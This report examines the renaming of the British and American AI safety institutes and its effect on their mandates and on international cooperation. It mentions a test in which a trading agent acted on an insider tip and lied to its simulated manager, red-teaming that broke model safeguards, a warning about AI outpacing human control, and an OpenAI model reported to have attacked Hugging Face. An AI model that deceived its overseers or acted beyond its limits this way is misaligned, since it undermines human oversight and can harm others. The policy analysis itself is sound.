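# The renaming of government AI safety institutes after 2024, and its effect on international cooperation

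## What the first institutes were for, and how safety differs from security

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models, studies how such models can cause harm, and shares its findings with other governments. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by October 2024 five other jurisdictions had one or something close to it. The first two have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed its name again in autumn 2026. The international network that joins these bodies also removed "safety" from its name in December 2025.

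A renamed institute may keep the same staff and run the same tests, or it may answer to different people, cover fewer risks and be less willing to tell other countries what its tests found. To judge which has happened, we need to know what the institutes did at the start and what changes when "security" replaces "safety". Nuclear power is a useful comparison because states have worked with both words there for decades. They opened reactor safety to foreign experts after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and after 2001 they cooperated on guarding nuclear material against terrorists.

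### What the institutes did

The British body changed its name twice before 2025. The government announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time), and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from Michelle Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, to a House of Lords committee. Her department published the institute's founding paper on 2 November, the second day of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.

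The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast and unexpected advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on making them safer, and share information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Testing came first, and according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute was to set up ways of examining powerful new models before their release, so that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework".

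Ministers gave two reasons for the state to test AI models itself. First, most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, some tests bear on national security and need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Security was therefore part of the case for a safety institute from the start.

The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes four kinds of test. Staff ran automated sets of questions to get a rough picture of a model's abilities. If the results were worrying, they brought in specialists to spend time with the model and try to break its safeguards, known as red-teaming. In "human uplift" studies, they planned to compare what a person with bad intentions could do with the model's help and with an ordinary internet search. The fourth kind of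 test looked at agents, systems that make plans and use tools such as web browsers with little supervision.

The institute studied a wide range of harms. To study misuse, it worked with the firm Trail of Bits and had experts judge how much a language model would help a novice through the stages of a cyberattack. They judged that it would help a little, on a limited number of tasks. Other work involved no attacker. In one experiment, staff described invented teenagers to a model and asked for career advice. The model suggested "diplomat" 93% of the time for a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, but 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent. In another, the institute's partner Apollo Research had a model manage a simulated share portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip in 70% of runs and frequently lied about it afterwards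 to its simulated manager. Apollo's test was a single artificial example, and the institute warned against inferring real-world rates from it.

The institute had no regulatory power. It would not certify any model as safe, and companies still decided whether to release their models. Its access to models depended on the companies' pledges. Araujo and colleagues mention press reports from April 2024 that some companies had failed to honour them, which the institute denied. Even with full access, the institute could not have tested every model. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and chose models by rough signs of danger, such as the computing power used to train them and how many people would be able to use them.

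Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave": technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They think the lack of powers helped, because it kept the institutes small, expert and out of political fights. The European Union's AI Office, set up at about the same time, took the other road and enforces a law. Within the first wave the differences were large:

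| | Where it sat | Resources in 2024 | Main line of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Initial £100 million, dozens of researchers | Running tests, research, summits |
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million, about a dozen staff | Guidelines and standards, planned tests |
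| Japan | An information technology agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Unclear | Surveys, standards, use of other institutes' tests |

By the time of the survey, October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial evaluation results. The oldest institute was then less than a year old, and the survey draws much of its evidence from plans and mission statements, so it shows what governments intended better than what the institutes achieved. It also records complaints relevant to the later renamings. Some critics thought the institutes were too narrow because they neglected innovation and national competitiveness, others because they neglected fairness and bias. Araujo and colleagues guessed that the French summit of 2025 might start a second wave, with innovation alongside safety.

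The third task, linking governments, went fairly well at first. According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and 11 countries agreed with the leading companies to work together on safety tests. The institute also housed the secretariat of an international scientific report on AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In June 2024 the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, before its release, and the American institute received the results.

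### Two words, one leaked recipe

The 2018 glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation for civil nuclear energy, defines nuclear safety as "the achievement of proper operating conditions, prevention of accidents and mitigation of accident consequences", so that radiation does no undue harm to people or the environment. A stuck valve is a safety problem under this definition. The glossary defines nuclear security as the "prevention and detection of, and response to, criminal or intentional unauthorized acts", such as theft, that involve radioactive material or the sites and activities connected with it.

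According to the glossary, there is no exact distinction between safety and security. Security concerns deliberate acts, while safety concerns harm from radiation whatever the cause. For example, stopping saboteurs from blowing up a store of radioactive material is a matter of security, and protecting the people downwind if they succeed is a matter of safety. The IAEA's *In nuclear safety and security, what is meant by a cliff edge* states that the agency issued the 2022 edition only as an interim one because specialists still had to reconcile several terms, particularly those related to security.

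In AI, safety means protection against harm from accidents, faults and unintended behaviour, while security means protection against deliberate hostile acts, such as attack, theft, sabotage or misuse.

The British founding paper counted harm from AI as a safety matter whether "deliberate or accidental", and kept "AI security" for protecting AI systems themselves against people who want to damage them or steal from them. A terrorist who gets help from a chatbot is a safety problem under this definition but a security problem under the nuclear one. By the nuclear definition, a good part of the institute's early work was security work, namely its tests of whether AI could help with cyberattacks and with dangerous chemistry and biology. The later renaming could therefore partly be a correction of the label.

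Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for the recipe of a dangerous substance. A student asks an innocent question for a chemistry lesson, the refusal fails to trigger, and the answer includes the recipe. The system has a fault, but nobody meant any harm. Now suppose an attacker words a request to get around the refusal and receives the same text. If someone acts on it, the damage is the same. The UK AI Safety Institute and the firm Faculty AI found both kinds of failure when they tested language models in 2023. Basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately, more elaborate tricks took a couple of hours, and in some cases the safeguards did not respond to a harmful request even when the testers used no trick.

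The developer should respond differently in the two cases. After the student's accident, it should tell people quickly, because other companies may have built the same fault into their own models and can't fix it until they know about it. The founding paper proposed a channel through which academics and the public could report harms and weaknesses, and it noted parallels to similar arrangements in nuclear power and food safety. After the attack, publishing the exact wording would let others reuse it, so the developer has good reason to tell only a few people, in confidence, until it has repaired the hole. *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information*, the IAEA's guidance on secrecy, similarly advises states to identify, classify and guard sensitive information because it may help people who plan a malicious act.

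But the same weakness let in both the student and the attacker. A full public report of the accident would also show attackers how to get in, while keeping the weakness secret would leave the next student exposed to it. Safety work therefore called for some secrecy even before the change of name. Under its original name, the UK AI Safety Institute already kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and it aimed to publish only a selection of its results.

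Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty. The IAEA calls safety and security "two sides of the same coin", since both exist to protect people and the environment from radiation, yet a step taken for one can harm the other. The IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* (2021) collects examples from a meeting of more than 120 participants from 64 member states. When outsiders request safety information about a plant, pieces that are harmless separately can together be useful to a saboteur. A shipment of radioactive material may cross a border between a regulator who shares information in full and one who shares it only with those who "need to know". National security rules may lead to a cargo being unloaded and repacked, which works against the safety principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. These are participants' views, and the IAEA stresses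 that they do not represent a consensus. Two of its expert groups have since issued a joint report which, according to the IAEA's *New Publication*, recommends communication that balances openness and confidentiality. This advice is sensible but doesn't specify where the balance lies.

AI complicates the distinction between safety and security in a way that reactors don't. Apollo's trading agent lied to its manager, and no hostile human was involved. Under the IAEA's wording this is a safety problem, because security concerns people's intentional acts. But the natural defences are to monitor the agent, limit its access and verify what it says, as an employer would with a dishonest employee. People who worry mostly about loss of control may therefore ask for measures that look like security.

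### Security as a way of presenting a problem

Scholars of international relations also use "security" to mean a way of presenting an issue, rather than a kind of protection. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998) developed the idea of securitization, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply to AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In securitization, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secrecy, begin to look justified. An issue is securitized when the audience is persuaded, whether or not the threat is real. In desecuritization, the issue stops being treated as such a threat and returns to ordinary politics, regulation or technical work.

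Olaf Corry (2012) described a milder process called riskification, which focuses on conditions that could lead to harm rather than on a named enemy. Its remedies are precaution, safety margins and rules meant to last. Macrosecuritization, a term from Buzan and Wæver (2009), is securitization on the largest scale. It groups many national fears under one overarching danger, in this case a danger to all humanity. This gives states a reason, in principle, to act together, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that in practice each state's concern for its own security can undermine the joint effort.

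The leaked recipe can be treated in all of these ways. A minister securitizes the leak if he warns that a hostile power will use such models to arm itself, and therefore classifies all test results. He riskifies it if he instead asks for tests before release and a margin of caution in what models may answer. He macrosecuritizes it if he warns that leaks of this kind endanger the whole species and that rivals must negotiate. In ordinary politics, people would bargain over how much help with chemistry homework to give up for a given reduction in leaks.

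None of this depends on whether a body has "safety" or "security" in its name. The British founding paper had "safety" in its title, but its foreword used a Cold War image, calling the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity", and the paper mentioned experts' fears of a permanent loss of control. That language is close to macrosecuritization, yet the paper proposed tests, research and shared information, which closely fits riskification. Conversely, a cybersecurity office can spend years on routine repairs without anyone invoking national survival.

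Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the same mixture in the United States. They coded 25 texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and found that the government used both the language of threat and the language of risk. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI leaned heavily towards risk. They conclude that managing risks allows more lasting and more cooperative responses than naming threats does. That is plausible, but counting words in American texts provides little evidence of how other states respond, so the claim needs other support.

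### Five questions for each case

Since the name alone is weak evidence, each renamed body calls for the same five questions.

1. What is it called, and what does its government mean by the words? The British definitions of 2023 show how far "safety" can stretch.
2. What does its mandate cover? An institute can stop studying bias or loss of control and keep its name, or change its name and go on studying both.
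3. Who directs it, and who pays? The first institutes answered to ministries of science, commerce and industry. The British one was to draw on the expertise of the defence and national security community, which is a different thing from taking orders from it.
4. What does it publish? Here a security framing ought to show early, in fewer results, vaguer ones, or results that only allied governments see. The comparison has to be with what the institute published before, since it never published everything.
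5. Which states does it work with? China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. A year later ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose *Mission Statement* (2024) lists Kenya and Singapore beside the United States and the European Commission. China was not on the list, and at that point every one of the bodies still had its old name.

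## The United Kingdom: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, a few days after an AI summit in Paris, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. He was speaking at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of defence and foreign ministers.

That day's UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the renamed institute would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Among other work, the team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre,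 the government's technical authority on cyber security. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

In the same release, Kyle said that the "work of the AI Security Institute won't change", while his department called the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised". These statements are hard to reconcile, though departments write press releases to make news. Comparing the institute's work before and after the announcement is a better way to judge how much changed.

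The release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on how AI could improve public services and speed up scientific research. A new government body called the Sovereign AI unit had negotiated it, and the government hoped to sign similar agreements with other leading companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies, and that his company would keep working with the institute on evaluations. The government thus presented Anthropic both as a partner in economic growth and as a company whose products it examines. Different parts of government handle these relationships, and nothing in the release suggests that one influenced the other. But the government now had a reason to stay on good terms with a company that its own institute might have to criticise.

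### Three explanations for the new name

On 24 February, Kyle explained the change again in a letter and a written statement. In the letter, to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name matched what the public would expect of such a body, and pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security. The statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), put more emphasis on continuity, saying that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had said much the same in the press release, which also gave the economic reason that public confidence in AI would lead to wider use and so to growth.

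The claim of continuity is roughly half right. Much of the early testing was already security work in the sense used in the nuclear field, where security means protection against deliberate harm, but the experiments with career advice and share trading did not involve anyone with hostile intent.

The meaning of "security" changed. In the founding paper, it meant protecting AI systems themselves. In February 2025, it meant protecting the public from people who use AI to develop weapons, attack computer networks, commit fraud or abuse children. Kyle then broadened it to include risks from the models. Both the letter and the statement cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. In the statement, Kyle called the institute "critical" to dealing with this. In the nuclear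 field, harm without an attacker is a matter of safety, so the British government's "security" of 2025 covers most of what its "safety" covered in 2023, with bias as the main exception.

Kyle's language did shift towards threats. He spoke of protecting citizens and allies from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", and the statement called on the democratic world to unite and keep its lead in AI. This is close to securitization, though the enemy is vague and Kyle did not ask for exceptional measures. He announced no new secrecy rules or emergency powers, and he promised to share the institute's research with allies.

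### What the institute added, kept and dropped

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Since February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Expert judgement of how much a model helps a novice | Tests of new models, comparison of open and closed models | Kept |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Tests of help with dangerous science | Further tests, including of help with laboratory work | Kept |
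| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | Joint team with the Home Office | Added |
| Loss of control | Apollo's test of a deceptive trading agent | Research on prevention, warning to the Prime Minister | Kept, more prominent |
| Effects on society | Bias in career advice | Persuasion by chatbots, with bias left to other programmes | Narrowed |

The clearest loss is the institute's work on bias. Kyle wrote in the statement that the team's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias, which was fair, since the institute had run a small experiment on the subject among many others. The press release went further by ruling out a focus on bias in future. According to Kyle's letter, his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which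 is meant to ensure that people adopt AI responsibly. These programmes are worth having, but paying for remedies is different from examining a powerful new model before its release, and Kyle named nobody who would look for bias at that stage. He named no earlier project on freedom of speech that would now stop, so ruling out a focus on that subject may have changed nothing in practice.

The institute did not visibly reduce its work on loss of control, the subject most likely to suffer if it had narrowed its focus to enemies and criminals. On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after the renaming was announced in Munich, it published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. On 3 April it named the 20 winners of its "systemic safety" grants, a programme that kept the word "safety" in its name. Both were probably under way before the renaming, so they are weak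 evidence of the institute's long-term priorities. Better evidence comes from November 2026, when the institute's directors chose loss of control as the subject of their warning to the Prime Minister.

In cyber security, Kyle did change the institute's instructions. "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from," he wrote to Onwurah, and he told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open-weight or closed. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers. By October 2026 the AI Security Institute featured a comparison of the two kinds on its website. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

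Both of those open models come from Chinese companies. Anyone can download them, so the institute needed no agreement with China to test them. The British government therefore learns a good deal about Chinese AI from such tests without the two states cooperating. The short gap between open and closed models also limits what secrecy about closed models can achieve. If the estimate of that gap is right, something comparable to today's best closed model will be freely available within about half a year, and its users will be able to remove whatever safeguards the developer built in.

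The institute also continued to study AI's effects on society other than bias. It ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and *Science* published the results. This research fits a security mandate because a hostile government could use a persuasive chatbot to spread propaganda, but it also helps explain how a chatbot may mislead its users without anyone intending it.

Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change was therefore mostly accurate about the subjects the institute studies, though crime was added and bias removed. The list of subjects doesn't show how the institute divides its staff and computing power among them, so a subject could stay on the list while receiving much less of both.

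### The AI Now Institute's objection

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, responded with a statement by its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. In her view, the partnership with the defence laboratory showed that the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security. She considered this dangerous because the models have cyber weaknesses that are hard to patch, and an adversary could extract sensitive data from their training. She welcomed the signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but warned that it might examine the systems only superficially in the name of security, and so help to clear them before they were ready. She called for independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

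Kyle's letter and statement, published ten days after the renaming, do not mention AI Now, but the letter is relevant to Khlaaf's first point. In it, he described the work with the defence laboratory as assessing the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning scientific skills that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Such research examines what a model could help people do, and it needn't lead to clearing anything for military use. Kyle also wrote as if the institute and the laboratory were already collaborating, whereas the press release had presented the partnership as new. Khlaaf's fear of a rubber stamp for defence systems therefore goes beyond what the documents show.

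Her point about independence is harder to dismiss, and the government did not really answer it. Neither the letter nor the statement contains any safeguard against pressure from industry. The statement instead describes the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading developers. This is true, since the companies let the institute test their models voluntarily. But relying on their goodwill gives the institute a reason to be lenient with them, and the new name does not change that.

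### Who directs the institute and who pays

The institute remains a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as it was before the renaming. The Home Office and the defence laboratory became its partners. In organisational terms, the renaming did not put the institute under the control of the security services.

The AI Security Institute's choice of leaders brought it closer to the intelligence agencies. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, the interim director in early 2026 was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. GCHQ employs many of the government's best cyber security specialists, so the appointment may reflect where the expertise is more than who controls the institute. Beaumont's appointment was also temporary, and by September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete. By November,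 de Zoete shared the post with Nate Burnikell.

A second link, to the Prime Minister's office, is probably more useful to the institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, who was then prime minister. Leung told the newspaper that she lost sleep over how slowly governments move compared with the technology. Someone in both roles can at least bring a worrying test result to the Prime Minister sooner.

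The institute has stayed well funded. The Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts the American counterpart's budget at about $10 million a year, or about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies some $80 million a year in Britain. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget has since put another £500 million behind AI testing and cyber defence, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, the government's plan for departmental budgets over several years. This single sum covers testing frontier models, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it can be for the institute.

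### What the public and Parliament can see

The institute continued to publish its findings after the renaming, which suggests that the security framing did not make it more secretive. In November and December 2024, under the old name, it and its American counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of two models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In December 2025, ten months after the renaming, it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across the field, which drew on two years of tests. According to the encyclopedia entry, the report found that AI systems now outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them.

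That second finding is sensitive because the same help could serve someone who wants to make a biological weapon, but the institute published it anyway. However, a report on trends is less useful than a report on a named model for holding a particular company to account. The institute did continue to examine individual models, and in April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the test attracted interest from other governments. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, said that in July Britain would publish good practice for evaluating models. A published guide would be a step towards openness for an institute that used to keep its methods confidential.

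Members of Parliament had a harder time getting a meeting with the institute. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons wrote to de Zoete that it had asked for one in July and had received no confirmation for almost two months, and it called for "urgent arrangements". A slow reply over the summer is weak evidence of secrecy and might just reflect disorganisation, but it came just as Parliament began to ask whether the institute could still do its job.

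### The American request

The institute's main value to Britain is that it sees models before the public does, but in September 2026 Anthropic did not give it an important one, Claude Mythos 5.1. De Zoete acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, adding that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models in the world and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in the Commons with Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. The article calls the body the "AI Safety Institute", nineteen months after Kyle renamed it.

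Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. An American official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before letting partners have the models.

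This is partly reasonable, because a model that is good at finding holes in software endangers everyone who hasn't yet fixed theirs, and each additional organisation with early access increases the risk that the model or its findings will leak. The official also said that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The institute's early access to Astra is consistent with that only if American testers had finished with the model first, or if officials applied the policy unevenly.

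It is also unclear whether the White House's request explains why the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1. Anthropic told the institute that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, which could have been the company's own decision, compliance with the White House, or both. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic twice declined to submit a model within a month. The request itself is better established, because a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government publicly played the matter down and said that the institute continued to work closely with the United States and both companies.

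On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This was less than three weeks after the request became public.

The episode is hard to use as evidence of how a security framing affects cooperation. Washington treated the institute as a possible risk even though Britain was one of America's closest partners, had promised to share its research with allies, and had given the institute a name that suited a defence audience. But the security argument that damaged cooperation was American, and there is no sign that the British name made it more or less likely. An AI Safety Institute would probably have received the same kind of request.

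It also reopened the argument about whether the institute is suited to its purpose. Bloomberg thought the request put the institute's future influence in doubt. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company called Datactics, went further in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, arguing that Britain shouldn't need the developers' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of doing business in the country. A law could bind companies that sell AI in Britain but not the American government, which could still forbid them to hand over a model. A company facing both demands might release its model later in Britain or not at all. Compulsion would also draw the institute into politics, which Araujo and colleagues thought it had avoided by having no powers. That objection is much weaker now, because by the autumn of 2026 the institute was in a political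 fight anyway.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

Seven weeks after the American reversal, de Zoete and Burnikell's (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* described where AI development was heading. Burnham asked the institute to publish the four-page letter on 30 November, the day he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister.

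The directors' letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Developers already use AI to help build their next models. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors warned that full self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They saw "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

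They also wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about this conclusion, a qualification that is part of the warning but easily lost in a headline. They seem to base the conclusion on two observations, that AI is taking over more of AI research and that present safeguards have known weaknesses. From these they predict that AI will take over research faster than people can fix the safeguards. Someone could accept both observations and still doubt the prediction, for instance because some step in the research continues to need people, or because AI also speeds up safety research.

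The institute's measurements give some support to the concern about speed. IT Pro reports that the institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Over two years, tasks become eight times longer if their length doubles every eight months, and about 28 times longer if it doubles every five. However, these tests measure hacking ability, which doesn't directly show how close a model is to running a research laboratory.

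By the nuclear definition, the letter's main warning is about safety, because it describes harm that nobody intends. A body with "security" in its name therefore gave the British government its most prominent warning yet of an AI accident. Burnham presented it alongside a security problem, a cyberattack that had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take services offline. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. Several commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought the prime minister had changed course, as he had shown little interest in AI when he took office. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to change his approach.

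Burnham spoke with the urgency of securitization, calling the moment a "dangerous tipping point" and wanting nations to "draw a line in the sand", but he proposed ordinary risk management. He wanted humans to be able to step in when a system goes wrong, developers to report incidents quickly, independent experts to check how developers manage the risks, and governments to keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors". Only the last of these concerns an enemy. He hopes that the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, will adopt these principles in 2027, when Britain chairs it, as a "Manchester Compact" on what his office called AI safety.

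The UK government has sought a wider range of partners since the renaming. In February 2025 Kyle promised to share research with allies and wanted the democratic world to keep its lead. In April 2026 Kendall spoke of working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, in a field that the United States and China dominate. In November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to "other countries" without limiting the offer to allies, and the G20 includes China. So far this is only an offer and a plan, and Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". The first test will come when the institute publishes details of new international standards, which are due before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

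## The United States: from AI Safety Institute to CAISI and CAISSI

On 3 June 2025, less than four months after the British renaming, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British had replaced "safety" with "security", but the new US name has neither word. "Standards" reflects the institute's place within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

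Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a planned name that kept "safety". Officials either changed their minds within a week or hadn't settled the question, so it would be unwise to read much into the final choice. Axios also reported that the institute had narrowly escaped heavy cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The institute had supporters in both parties, but the Biden administration had created it, and a new name may have made it easier for Trump's officials to keep it. Axios expected the resources the administration gave NIST to be a better sign of its priorities than the name.

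### Lutnick's six tasks

In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In the same paragraph, he promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". The two claims are consistent if his complaint was about binding rules, since he wanted CAISI to work with companies through voluntary agreements, as the institute had before. He kept national security as the main reason for the government to test AI. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

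He gave CAISI six tasks. The closest to the old institute's work is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The institute also worked mainly on guidelines and standards, but for safety in general.

CAISI also leads unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may endanger national security. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. "Demonstrable" may be the most restrictive word in the mandate, because testers can show that a current model finds holes in software but not that a later model will escape its developer's control. At best, they can find early signs of that risk, such as the trading agent that lied in the British institute's experiment. On a strict reading, the mandate would not cover the kind of warning that the British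 directors sent to their prime minister in November 2026.

Read loosely, the word excludes very little. Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as", so they aren't an exhaustive list, and events have since made some kinds of loss of control easy to demonstrate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, cited the attack the same week as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. Bias is also easy to demonstrate, as the British experiment with career advice showed, but Lutnick's mandate leaves it out because it doesn't obviously threaten national security.

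Two further tasks concern foreign AI. CAISI is to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", follow the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. It is also to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden features that let someone gain access to a system or change what it does. Any country that imports software might reasonably want to search it for backdoors. Following the competition is different, because an American company that loses customers to a Chinese one has not suffered a harm that testing a model could prevent.

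Lutnick told CAISI to coordinate its tests with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the intelligence agencies, and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. He also mentioned regular cooperation with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. That detail became more significant in 2026, when the government used export controls against an American AI company.

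CAISI's remaining task matters most for cooperation between states. It is to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Governments and companies have long used technical standards to favour their own industries, but here the same small office must both evaluate models and defend American interests, and these roles fit together badly. When CAISI tells the European Commission that a model is less dangerous than it looks, European officials have to consider whether this is a technical finding or an argument from a government that opposes their law. The goal of "dominance" makes cooperation harder still, because only one country can dominate the body that adopts a common test, even if several would gain from the test itself.

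The American renaming therefore took the opposite approach to the British one in wording but a similar one in substance. Lutnick left "security" out of the name but built the mandate around it. He used the word more narrowly than Kyle, who had put it in the British name and extended it to cover risks from the models themselves. Lutnick also went further towards securitization, because he wrote of adversaries throughout, while Kyle had been vague about the enemy. But like Kyle, he asked for no exceptional powers, and much of his statement was about removing restrictions.

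### What the center kept

American officials had tied the institute to national security before Trump returned to office. On 20 November 2024, the institute set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests, attack models together to find weaknesses, and jointly assess national security risks in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities.

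The taskforce was meant to maintain American leadership in AI and to stop adversaries from turning American innovation against the United States, aims that would have suited Lutnick's statement. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called safe and trustworthy AI "a public safety and national security imperative". Lutnick, her successor, kept the reference to security but dropped the one to safety. CAISI took over the taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

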